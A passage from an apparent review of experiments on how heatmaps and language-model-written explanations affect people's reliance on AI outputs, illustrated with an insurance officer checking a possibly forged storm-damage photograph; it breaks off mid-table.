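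An officer's own judgement of a photograph still adds some information. Suppose officers do as well as Tan and colleagues' participants did with environmental damage, calling 72.4% of fakes and 38.6% of genuine photographs fake. The chance that a flagged photograph is forged then rises from 27% to about 41% if the officer also thinks it is fake, and falls to about 14% if the officer thinks it is genuine. This is a bigger change than the invented heatmap produced, but neither figure would justify refusing a claim without further investigation. The calculation also assumes that the officer's errors are independent of the system's, which is much less plausible if the officer has already seen the red patch.

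For photographs like the storm claimant's, the heatmap mostly fails Fok and Weld's test. It can direct officers to an obvious flaw, but if the photograph has none, they usually can't tell whether the flag is right.

### A misread number plate

A system's reading of a number plate is much easier to check. Suppose a parking camera photographs a car and a system reads the plate as "K8 417". The officer sees an enlarged picture of the plate with the system's reading underneath, and notices that the plate is actually "KB 417". The system has misread the B as an 8 and is about to send the fine to the wrong person.

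The officer can confirm a correct reading as easily as reject a wrong one, without any knowledge of machine learning. The check works even if the enlarged picture doesn't faithfully explain how the system reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, being able to check the answer matters more than faithfulness, and that seems right here.

The officer can check only whether the system read the plate correctly, not who parked the car or whether somebody copied the plate. If mud covers the second character, the officer may have to guess it too, because a heatmap over the mud won't reveal it.

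Some evidence about the storm photograph would be just as easy to check. If the system found the same picture in a news report about an earlier storm, it could show the officer the report, and the officer could compare the roofs in the two pictures. Finding no match would prove nothing, but a match could settle whether the photograph shows the claimant's damage.

A physical inspection can make it less important whether a picture is forged. Kamali and colleagues report that after a small earthquake in December 2025, somebody posted an AI-generated picture showing a railway bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Network Rail stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, which delayed 32 services. The inspection could establish whether the bridge was safe, which no analysis of the picture could have done. Likewise, an inspector who visits the claimant's house can see whether the roof has a hole.

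## Experiments with heatmaps, alone and combined with text

Heatmaps help people in some experiments, make no difference in many and do harm in others. Müller's 2024 review covers 68 studies that measured how well people did a task with heatmaps. In 47 of them, researchers compared heatmaps with no explanation. Heatmaps improved performance in 55.3% of these 47 studies, worsened it in 29.8% and had no effect in 70.2%. The figures add up to more than 100% because a single study can have several results, such as a benefit for one kind of picture and no effect for another.

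The percentages show what share of studies reported each outcome, but not how large the effects were. Müller also set no minimum quality standard, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests. Some of the null results may come from studies that were too small to detect a modest effect, and some of the benefits and harms may be due to chance.

Most of the systems were older types of convolutional network, such as ResNet and VGG, and more than half of the studies used Grad-CAM. At least 62% of the studies had lay participants, and about 9% had experts on the kind of picture shown. About 69% used pictures of everyday things that lay people easily recognise, so their results are an imperfect guide to pictures that an official cannot judge.

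### Understanding the system and judging the picture

The results depend heavily on the task. Müller distinguishes tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output or finding a bias, from tasks about the image, such as naming the species of a bird. Heatmaps helped more often with tasks about the AI.

The evidence that heatmaps help people is most consistent for finding biases and bugs. In two of the studies, people who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased AI for sale, although they did not reject it completely. But heatmaps did not help people understand why an AI confused two similar species of fox, presumably because the maps looked almost the same whether the AI was right or wrong.

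Even when heatmaps help people predict an AI's output, the gain can be small. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) asked 64 people whether a VGG network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new picture. For each of 14 pictures, participants first looked at 12 similar ones on which the network had been right or wrong. Those who saw heatmaps on these examples predicted the output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not and 50% for random guessing.

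The claims officer's main task is about the image, and Müller found that heatmaps had little benefit for tasks of this kind. They did not help people estimate the age of a face, and they usually did not help doctors classify medical images or sonar experts recognise mines. Müller suggests that a heatmap is useful when the hard part is knowing where to look. Someone guessing a person's age already knows where the wrinkles are and has trouble judging how many years they add.

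One exception was that people who got heatmaps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart did better in a later test. An office could try this in training, but only for signs of forgery that people can see once somebody points them out.

### Whether the AI is right

Heatmaps helped in tasks about the AI mostly when the AI was wrong, and in tasks about the image only when the AI was right. Müller's explanation is that someone studying an AI needs to notice when it does something odd, while someone classifying an image needs to find the right evidence, and a heatmap for a wrong answer points to the wrong evidence.

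Müller reports a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues in which heatmaps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present, but led them to diagnose problems in normal images. Honest claimants face a similar danger, because a red patch could lead the officer to find a fault in a genuine photograph of a storm-damaged roof.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, explain why heatmaps can help people notice an AI's mistakes. They propose that people at first expect an AI to give the answer they would give themselves. When people see a heatmap, they compare it with the regions they would have marked to justify each possible answer. The more it resembles the regions for one answer, the more likely they think it is that the AI chose that answer:

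$$P(c \mid e) \propto P(c)\,\exp\left[-\lambda\,(1-s_c)\right]$$

Here $P(c)$ is how likely the person thought answer $c$ was before seeing the heatmap $e$, $s_c$ is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the regions people would mark for that answer, and $\lambda$ is how strongly people react to the comparison.

Suppose an officer sees the storm photograph without its score and thinks there is a 40% chance that the system flagged it. The officer would mark the roof edge to justify "fake" and the splintered beams to justify "genuine". The heatmap has a similarity of 0.8 with the "fake" regions and 0.3 with the "genuine" ones, and $\lambda$ is 2. Seeing the heatmap multiplies the officer's initial odds of a flag, 40 to 60, by $e^{2(0.8-0.3)}\approx 2.7$, so the officer now thinks a flag is about 64% likely.

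Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 pictures, 59 of which a ResNet had misclassified. Without heatmaps, participants expected the network to be right 73% of the time. Heatmaps raised the share of participants' correct predictions by 14 percentage points on the pictures the network got wrong, and lowered it by about 3 points on the others. The theory's predictions for each picture also correlated closely with participants' answers (rank correlation 0.86).

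If the theory is right, people judge a heatmap by how well it matches their own reasoning. That works fairly well for everyday objects, where an odd heatmap often comes with an odd answer, but badly for detectors of AI-generated images, which may use evidence people would never think to mark.

### Misreading a highlighted region

People can also be wrong about which feature a heatmap shows. In a 2018 test, researchers trained image classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, some with a caption printed on them. They measured how much each classifier relied on the captions by testing it on pictures without any. Then 50 online participants looked at heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the classifier.

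Participants identified the more important of two features from the heatmaps only 52% of the time, when chance was 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The researchers used two heatmap methods, and whenever one conveyed the right answer, the other did not. An officer who sees some red over a date stamp and some over the roof has similar trouble telling which mattered.

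In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) studied what people expect a highlighted region to mean. They trained a network to distinguish two kinds of computer-drawn animal by leg position, and arranged the training pictures so that colour also indicated the answer in doubtful cases. Participants judged which of five features, such as legs, colour and background, were relevant to the network's decisions.

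One group saw rows of pictures in which highlights marked where one pattern inside the network occurred, with a different pattern for each row, unlike ordinary heatmaps. This group was right 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Another group saw 50 pictures sorted by the network's output, without highlights, and was right 81% of the time.

Part of the problem was that 38 participants expected heatmaps to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. They thought that if the legs mattered, the highlight should cover only the legs. One complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". A highlight over the whole animal could mean that its colour, its shape or its legs mattered, because it covers all three.

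The red patch in the storm case is just as ambiguous. If a second torn edge has no colour, an officer who expects complete highlighting could also conclude that the system checked that edge and found it genuine.

The success of the sorted pictures suggests that an office could cheaply show officers a page of earlier photographs arranged by score instead. Officers might notice, for example, that the system often flags dark pictures. This would work only for features that people can see.

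Readers can also misinterpret word highlighting. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, 2022) found that word length influenced how important lay readers thought a word was, even though the highlighting showed its importance directly. A caseworker reading a flagged benefits application could make the same mistake.

A better heatmap does not necessarily solve these problems. Müller found that even badly distorted heatmaps often did not measurably harm performance, perhaps because people had little use for heatmaps anyway. In one experiment, well-placed heatmaps made people agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. In all the studies that Müller found, it helped to add information about what the AI had detected in the highlighted place, for instance by showing similar pictures from its training data. This supports combining heatmaps with text, provided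 the text describes what the system actually detected.

### Factory workers and radiologists

The strongest evidence for heatmaps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. In 2021, they asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland to inspect 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. An image-analysis system gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. Half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

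Senoner and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of defective boards that workers rejected and the share of faultless boards that they approved. In 2024, they repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Both the workers and the radiologists did better with heatmaps and took no longer.

| | Factory: score only | Factory: score and heatmap | Radiology: score only | Radiology: score and heatmap |
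|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced accuracy** | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| **Defects or lesions found** | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| **Right AI predictions followed** | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| **Wrong AI predictions overruled** | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

These are good experiments because the participants were professionals doing realistic work, and everyone saw the same scores, which isolates the effect of the heatmap. The factory workers also became better at both parts of appropriate reliance, following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones. Nearly three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone.

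The radiologists' results are less reassuring. With heatmaps, they agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy rose because the AI was usually right. In an office where most of the AI's flags are wrong, the same change in behaviour could lower accuracy.

The figures for wrong predictions are based on very few pictures. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The radiologists' decline from 57.7% to 50.8% is therefore about a third of an X-ray per radiologist, and a different set of five errors might have produced a different result.

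Senoner and colleagues also gave the factory task to online participants who had no experience of the work. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, almost as much as the 7.7 points gained by factory workers. This is encouraging for officials because it shows that people can benefit from heatmaps without professional knowledge.

But circuit boards are particularly well suited to heatmaps, because many of the defects were missing or wrong components, which people can often recognise once they know where to look. An official checking a scanned form for a missing signature could do the same, but the claims officer usually can't, since a good fake may have no visible flaw.

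A student thesis from Brno, closer in subject to the storm case, reported that heatmaps offset the harm from wrong advice about deepfakes. The result is promising, but a single student project is weak evidence, particularly when larger experiments on other kinds of pictures have produced conflicting results about wrong advice.

### Text and heatmaps for chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues compared heatmaps and text directly in 2024. In their study, 85 doctors and medical students each looked at 80 chest X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: AI advice without an explanation, with a heatmap, with text, and with both. The advice named one possible finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 70% of the time.

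Participants thought they were using four different AI models, but all the advice came from the same convolutional network. A smaller language component, trained on sentences from radiologists' reports, generated the text from the network's internal representation of the X-ray and the predicted finding. The text could therefore contain details about the lungs that the heatmap did not show. Truss and colleagues' experiment used a newer design, in which a general-purpose language model describes a finished graphic.

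Accuracy over all the cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but this average combines differences that partly cancelled each other out. When the advice was wrong, people who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people who saw text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only a heatmap. They also agreed with the AI more often overall, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

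The same inclination helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, people with text alone were 6.6 points more accurate than people with a heatmap and 5.7 points more accurate than people with both. People with text alone may have been less put off by a bad explanation, and did not necessarily understand these cases better.

### Right or wrong advice, good or bad explanation

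To analyse these effects, Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how much correct information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then divided the explanations at the median into a better and a worse half. Together with whether the advice was right, this gives four kinds of case, with an example of each from the study:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
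|---|---|---|
| **Better explanation** | *Convincing*: the AI correctly suggests pneumonia and explains it well | *Misleading*: the AI wrongly suggests bleeding in the lungs, but the explanation contains much that is correct |
| **Worse explanation** | *Confusing*: the AI correctly suggests that the patient has inhaled fluid or food, but explains it badly | *Revealing*: the AI wrongly suggests a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanation gives the mistake away |

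An explanation can be correct about the X-ray while the advice is wrong. For example, it may accurately describe a cloudy area in the lower lung but attribute the cloudiness to the wrong disease. The radiologists did not assess faithfulness.

Explanations should help in convincing and revealing cases, where their quality matches the correctness of the advice. In these cases, participants with both a heatmap and text were 6.3 percentage points more accurate than those without an explanation, 7.1 points more than those with text alone and 4.5 points more than those with a heatmap alone.

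In confusing and misleading cases, explanations generally did harm. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps and by 3.9 points with the combination, although the second drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Text alone was especially risky in misleading cases, where it made people 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than they were with no explanation.

Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons, which makes it more likely that some of the differences arose by chance. After they corrected for this, some results were no longer significant, but the benefit of combining text and heatmaps in convincing and revealing cases remained significant. This benefit is therefore the best supported of their findings about the different types of explanation.

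How much explanations help in a real system depends on how often each kind of case occurs. Kayser and colleagues selected their cases so that good and bad explanations were about equally common. A system that explains its right answers well and its wrong ones badly would produce mostly convincing and revealing cases. Improving the explanations without improving the advice could make matters worse, because some revealing cases would become misleading.

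### What participants preferred

Participants' preferences poorly predicted which explanations helped them. The table shows how they ranked the conditions, how long they took, and how accurate they were in convincing and revealing cases.

| Shown with the advice | Average rank (1 is best) | Share ranking it first | Seconds per X-ray | Accuracy in convincing and revealing cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
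| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 42.8 | 76.5% |
| Heatmap and text | 2.05 | 40.0% | 43.1 | 83.6% |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 36.0 | 77.3% |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 6.7% | 39.6 | 79.1% |

Text had the best average rank, even though people with text alone were slightly less accurate in these cases than people without any explanation. Heatmaps ranked last. Participants also thought the model with heatmaps was on average 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate.

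An office that asked its staff which display they liked would probably choose text alone. This preference may also explain the overreliance, since people who overestimate a model have less reason to question it. Kayser and colleagues suggest that the text's assertive or human-like tone may have contributed.

Participants took about 7 seconds longer per X-ray with text and a heatmap than with unexplained advice, but hardly longer than with text alone. Adding a heatmap would therefore take little extra time in an office that already shows text, though it is harder to predict whether it would improve decisions.

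### Readers who cannot judge the image

The combination helped Kayser and colleagues' participants because they could, to some extent, tell good explanations from bad ones. If the text mentioned fluid at the base of the left lung and the heatmap marked the right shoulder, they could look at both places and become suspicious. An official who cannot judge the image cannot check most of an explanation this way, so all four kinds of case may look alike.

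The claims officer can still catch some errors in the explanation, such as text that mentions a chimney when the house has none, or text about the roof when the heatmap marks the garden. But the officer cannot tell from these errors whether the flag is also wrong, because the language model may have described a correctly flagged picture badly.

The tendency of text to make people agree with the AI seems more likely to carry over to officials, because it does not depend on medical skill. It might even be stronger among officials, who have less knowledge with which to question a confident sentence, but Kayser and colleagues did not test this. Mehrotra and colleagues' study of retired police officers gives another reason for caution, because the officers' trust rose while their decisions did not improve.

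Wrong advice would also be much more common among the storm system's flags than in the X-ray study. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 49 of the 67 flags (73%) were wrong, compared with 30% of the advice in the X-ray study. If showing text alone instead of the combination made officers accept another 7.3% of those wrong flags, three or four more households with genuine photographs would be affected. That number is only an illustration, but a choice of format that makes no difference on average in one setting can cause a loss in another where more of the advice is wrong.

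There is also little reason to expect text to help as much in the storm case as it did with the X-rays. The X-ray text drew on the network's own representation of the image, whereas the storm text is written only from a heatmap and adds no new evidence.

### Highlights and written directions in a maze

Text does not always persuade people. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked online participants which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, some saw the AI's path highlighted in the maze, and some read the path as directions such as "left, up, right".

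Vasconcelos and colleagues expected people to weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right. In small and medium mazes, highlights made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes (50 by 50 squares), participants with highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those with no explanation. A maze that size is hard to solve alone, so a highlighted path saves a lot of effort.

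Written directions led to more overreliance than highlights did in both medium and large mazes, but no more than giving no explanation. Participants probably found the directions too tedious to trace through the maze and accepted the suggestion without checking it. In the X-ray study, by contrast, text sometimes made people agree with wrong advice more often than no explanation did. A fluent medical sentence is easier to read than a list of directions and sounds more like a reason to accept the advice.

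The text in the storm case is more like the medical sentence, because it takes a few seconds to read but is hard to check.

The maze experiments were also unusually favourable to explanations. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who checked could see the mistake. In Kayser and colleagues' terms, all the wrong advice came with a revealing explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. A heatmap for a wrongly flagged photograph contains no comparable sign that the AI has made a mistake.

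Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze. A claims officer may have the opposite incentive if managers count closed cases, because investigating each flag properly leaves less time for the others.

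## Experiments with text written by language models

General-purpose language models can write a fluent explanation of almost any graphic, and people shown such an explanation tend to feel that they understand the system better. Truss and colleagues measured this feeling in August 2026 with 128 online participants. Other experiments on whether such text also improves decisions have had much less encouraging results.

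### Seven graphics with and without text

Truss and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations of seven published graphics. One was the circuit-board heatmap from Senoner and colleagues' factory study. Another coloured the words of a short biography by how much they influenced a prediction of the person's job. The other five were charts about credit risk, heart attacks, bike rentals, a patient's risk of death and manufacturing quality.

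Each participant rated all seven graphics twice, once with the text underneath and once without it. Half of the participants saw the versions without text first. Both versions also showed the name of the graphic and a short description of what the system did.

| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Graphic alone | Graphic and text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the model works | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 |
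| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 |

A gain of 0.35 is equivalent to about one rating in three rising by a point, but responses varied a lot. With text, 55.5% of participants rated their understanding higher, 18.8% the same and 25.8% lower. An earlier round with 63 people and explanations by GPT-4o produced similar gains of 0.43 and 0.30, so the effect doesn't depend on one language model.

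Understanding rose most for the circuit-board heatmap (+0.53) and least for the coloured biography (+0.19), which participants had found easiest to begin with. This suggests that text helps most where the graphic is hard to read, but the differences between graphics could be due to chance.

Participants who rarely used explanation tools gained more on both ratings than those who used them often. Most officials have little experience with such tools, so they would probably report large gains too. The sample was unusual because 59.4% said they used explanation tools at least weekly, though some of them may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

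Trust also rose more among people who often used AI in everyday life, and more among people with at least a master's degree (+0.42) than among those without one (+0.16). Truss and colleagues looked at many such differences after the fact and advise caution about the education difference. Still, this result is a reason not to assume that educated staff will be harder to persuade.

### What the ratings leave open

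Participants in this experiment did not have to predict what a system would do, identify wrong outputs or act on correct ones. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand the graphics or only given them an illusion of understanding. For high-stakes uses, they recommend comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance.

The time participants spent on each page makes an illusion of understanding more plausible. The circuit-board text is about 200 words long, which would take most people most of a minute to read. The median participant spent 14.8 seconds on that page, including the time needed to enter the ratings, compared with 16.0 seconds for the heatmap alone. Most participants can't have read the whole text, yet this graphic had the largest gain in perceived understanding.

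In the earlier round, the median time for the same graphic rose from 14.7 to 31.6 seconds when it came with text. Those participants probably read more, but their average gains across all seven graphics were only slightly larger. An orderly block of text under a heatmap may reassure people even if they only skim it. The researchers could not test this because they did not include a control text of similar length and style that explained nothing.

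The result for trust is also weaker than the result for understanding. Every participant saw each graphic with and without text, so they could easily guess what the researchers were comparing. Truss and colleagues therefore compared only the first seven ratings of each participant, when half had seen text and half had not. The gain in understanding was still 0.35, but the gain in trust shrank to 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.32. This comparison is much less precise, so it neither confirms nor refutes the main result.

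Another problem is that the prompt required more than an explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol had to conclude with how the graphic helps real users, support the idea of people and AI working together, and include "any relevant accuracy improvements" from the original studies. The circuit-board text ended with the finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

Those figures are correct, but they describe what factory workers achieved with heatmaps and are not evidence that the system is right about this particular board. Participants read the figures, or at least could see them, just before rating their trust in the prediction.

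Three of the seven texts contained performance figures, and one of the three was unfavourable. Without these three graphics, the gains were still 0.33 and 0.22, so the performance figures explain little of the effect. But the same prompt produced all seven texts, so leaving some out can't show how much of the gain came from the prompt's favourable framing.

### Why more trust is not calibrated trust

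Truss and colleagues did not compare trust in right outputs with trust in wrong ones, so their results can't show whether the text improved calibration. The comparison wasn't possible for three of the graphics, which showed how a model behaves in general rather than a single prediction that could be right or wrong. Participants' trust in "the model's prediction" rose by 0.26 for these graphics, as much as for the other four.

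Suppose a text makes officials accept the system's output more often. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are right, $a$ the rise in how often officials accept right outputs, and $b$ the rise in how often they accept wrong ones. If officials can only accept or reject, the share of correct decisions changes by

$$\Delta = p\,a - (1-p)\,b$$

In the storm example, 27% of flags were right. If a reassuring text raised officers' acceptance rate by 10 percentage points for right and wrong flags alike, the share of correct decisions would fall by 4.6 points (0.27 × 10 − 0.73 × 10). Out of 67 flags, officers would catch about two more forgeries and turn away about five more honest households.

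In an office where 90% of flags are right, the same text would raise the share of correct decisions by 8 points. Officers in both offices would still be no better at telling right flags from wrong ones, because that requires $a$ to be larger than $b$. A manager who saw the 8-point gain might wrongly conclude that the text had taught officers when to trust the system.

### People deciding with neutral and persuasive text

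Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, measured decisions directly. They recruited 320 people online and gave each 20 cases. Half the participants judged whether a pupil would pass a class, and the other half judged whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year. For each case, participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time.

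One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw an explanation by GPT-4o, written in a neutral style, a persuasive style or, in the prompt's wording, "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The last kind could be absurd, as in one text that described a woman as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". There was no heatmap or other attribution, so these were self-explanations.

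None of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right, but the neutral ones made people follow the prediction more often. The type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in reliance. Marusich and colleagues had expected reliance to increase with persuasiveness, but it was highest with neutral text and declined with propaganda, perhaps because people found the propaganda unconvincing.

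An office therefore can't prevent overreliance just by banning salesmanship from its explanations. A sober paragraph was enough to make people defer more.

Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed right ones more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the finding that accuracy did not change. When 70% of predictions are right, a 5-point rise in reliance on both kinds improves accuracy by only 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. A somewhat larger rise for wrong predictions would cancel that gain.

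The explanations reduced participants' discernment even though participants learned after every case whether they had been right, an advantage that claims officers usually lack.

Persuasive text may have had other drawbacks. People took much longer to decide after reading propaganda. Fewer participants did better than GPT-4o in the two persuasive groups (22.5% and 23.8%) than in the groups that saw only the prediction (30.0%) or read neutral text (31.2%), though this difference could be due to chance.

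GPT-4o is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found similar patterns in the wording. They expect similar results, but they did not test the newer texts on people.

### Language models in place of readers

Lukassen and colleagues ran the other large test of usefulness without human participants. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both wrote explanations and judged cases using those explanations, making 2,730 judgments in total. The results show how an explanation affects another language model's answers, so they are only indirect evidence about people.

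The system in this study predicted a French household's electricity use for the coming week from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. The language models explained its predictions for 60 weeks, using SHAP contributions and the system's average error. The judges then did several tasks with and without the text. In the first three rows of the table, they had the SHAP values in both cases.

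| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the prediction's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, repeated with a control text | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the output changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that normal inputs are reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise that falsified inputs are unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

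The differences in the first five rows are too small to be evidence of a benefit, though they don't rule one out. The figures are noisy. In the first two rows, the judges had the same task and the same information without text, but scored 41.7% one time and 45.0% the other.

The control text in the second row explained a different week, so its content was wrong for the case. Judges who received it were right 45.8% of the time. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.90, compared with 3.95 for the correct text and 3.81 for no text. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever it contains.

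The evidence for this important idea is thin. The rise with the control text was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051), and in the first experiment, adding text to the SHAP values and error figures didn't significantly raise confidence. The control is well worth repeating with people, particularly since Truss and colleagues' participants seem to have skimmed.

The last row shows the strongest result. Lukassen and colleagues falsified the inputs so that the household appeared to have used about 50 kilowatt-hours or less in each recent winter week, or up to about 330 in summer, compared with an average of about 177. The system still produced predictions, and SHAP contributions for them. The language models described these contributions as if nothing were wrong, and judges who had this text detected half as many of the falsified cases as they did without it.

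Every one of those texts could have passed a check against the SHAP table. An accurate description of what the system did with abnormal inputs can make those inputs look normal. Something similar could happen in the claims office if a new phone or messaging app altered photographs in a way that was new to the detector. The detector would still give a score, the software would draw a red patch, and the language model would write about the roof edge.

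Lukassen and colleagues suggest checking separately whether an input is unusual and showing the result before the generated text. That seems sensible, because a reader who has already seen a plausible explanation has less reason to look for a problem.

The prompt also asked the language model to explain how much confidence a reader could place in the forecast. For one week in November, the model wrote "You can reasonably trust the prediction" and suggested a margin of 25 kilowatt-hours. Actual consumption was about 33 kilowatt-hours above the forecast, which isn't an unusual error for this system. But the model based its reassurance on average error figures, which are the same every week, so it could just as easily have written the same thing if the inputs had been falsified.

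### Tests and ratings that favour text

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that text improves real understanding. The researchers used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into short stories called XAIstories. In one of their surveys, lay people played a bank employee and answered questions about loan applicants, sometimes with a SHAP chart and sometimes with a story. The questions included which one-sentence summary best explained the assessment, and how the decision would probably change if two features rose or fell.

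People answered correctly significantly more often with the stories. This is better evidence than a rating because most of the questions had known answers. The result is also plausible, since a SHAP chart can contain dozens of features, while each story had at most eight sentences and covered only the most important ones.

But people can understand an explanation well and still be unable to judge the output. Choosing the right summary of a story mostly tests reading. The question about changing features tests more than that, but SHAP values don't strictly answer it, because they show what a feature's current value contributed, not what a different value would do. According to Marusich and colleagues' summary of the study, the improved understanding did not affect whether people's loan decisions agreed with the AI's.

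The prompt for the stories also told GPT-4 whether the prediction was accurate, which a claims office doesn't know when it needs the explanation. GPT-4 may well have written less confident stories when told that a prediction was wrong.

Most of the other favourable evidence is opinion. In another survey by Martens and colleagues, more than 90% of the general audience found the stories convincing, but the researchers had prompted the language model to write a plausible, fluent story. In *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (Chao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), about three quarters of respondents rated stories based on SHAP as more comprehensible.

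*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) compared lay people with experts, but had only five lay people and two doctors. The participants looked at SHAP charts from a system that predicts liver disease and rated how understandable the charts were alone, with a generic explanation by ChatGPT, and with one based on descriptions of the features and the system's purpose.

| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Chart alone | Generic text | Text with context |
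|---|---|---|---|
| Five lay people | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Two doctors | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

With text that gave context, the lay people reached about the same level as the doctors had with the chart alone. The doctors found the text harmless but wanted it short, while some lay people particularly valued reading it in their own language. Officials would resemble the lay people when looking at a detector's heatmap, and perhaps the doctors when looking at features from their own claim forms. An office might therefore need a full explanation for one system and a single line for another.

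In adding the context that made these texts easier to follow, ChatGPT also added claims that SHAP could not have shown. One text noted a patient's high liver enzyme level and added that it was "possibly due to alcohol use". This is a medically reasonable explanation, but nothing in the SHAP chart was about drinking. In a benefits office, a similar remark could put a suspicion about a claimant on file without any measurement to support it.

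### Sources and contradictions

Other parts of a text might help people tell right answers from wrong ones, even if the reasons in it make them accept both. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) first describes a study of 16 people who used ChatGPT to answer questions, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants looked for sources to check the answers against, and became suspicious when ChatGPT's statements contradicted each other.

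Kim and colleagues then tested these features on 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Theta's answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity so they could compare all eight combinations.

| Feature of the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
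|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Links to sources | Rose, but less than with an explanation | Fell |
| Explanation that contradicts itself | Not examined | Fell |

Explanations and sources both made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, so the two would have looked equally useful on those measures alone. Only sources led people to rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, as calibration requires.

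The result for contradictions is less certain. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that the language models happened to produce, in three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers, instead of inserting their own. Those three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. Still, it makes sense that people trust an answer less when the reasons for it can't all be true.

In He and Martens's experiments, a reviewer that improved the flow of explanations reintroduced errors. Polishing generated text could also remove contradictions that would have made a reader suspicious. If a text about the storm photograph places the suspicious area on the roof edge in one sentence and in the garden in the next, the office should withhold the text and find out why the sentences disagree rather than ask a language model to reconcile them.

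Sources help only if people can use them. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on links. The answers in their own experiment were also facts that somebody had written down, but usually no web page shows whether a photograph of a particular roof is genuine, unless the same picture has appeared in an old news report.

### What informs and what only persuades

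A text can inform readers about the graphic or about the answer. In the circuit-board text, the line "Yellow marks regions that strongly influenced the model's defect assessment" explains the graphic to readers who didn't know what yellow meant. This kind of help probably accounts for some of the gains that Truss and colleagues and Martens and colleagues found. But the line would be the same for every board, so it can't help anyone decide whether this one is defective.

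A text helps readers judge the system's answer only if it includes something that would probably have been different had the answer been wrong, or something that lets them check the answer. In the storm case, the language model would have written about unnatural texture whether the photograph was forged or genuine, so the phrase can only persuade readers.

| Part of a text | Would it probably differ if the flag were wrong? | What it does |
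|---|---|---|
| Key to the colours | No | Informs about the heatmap |
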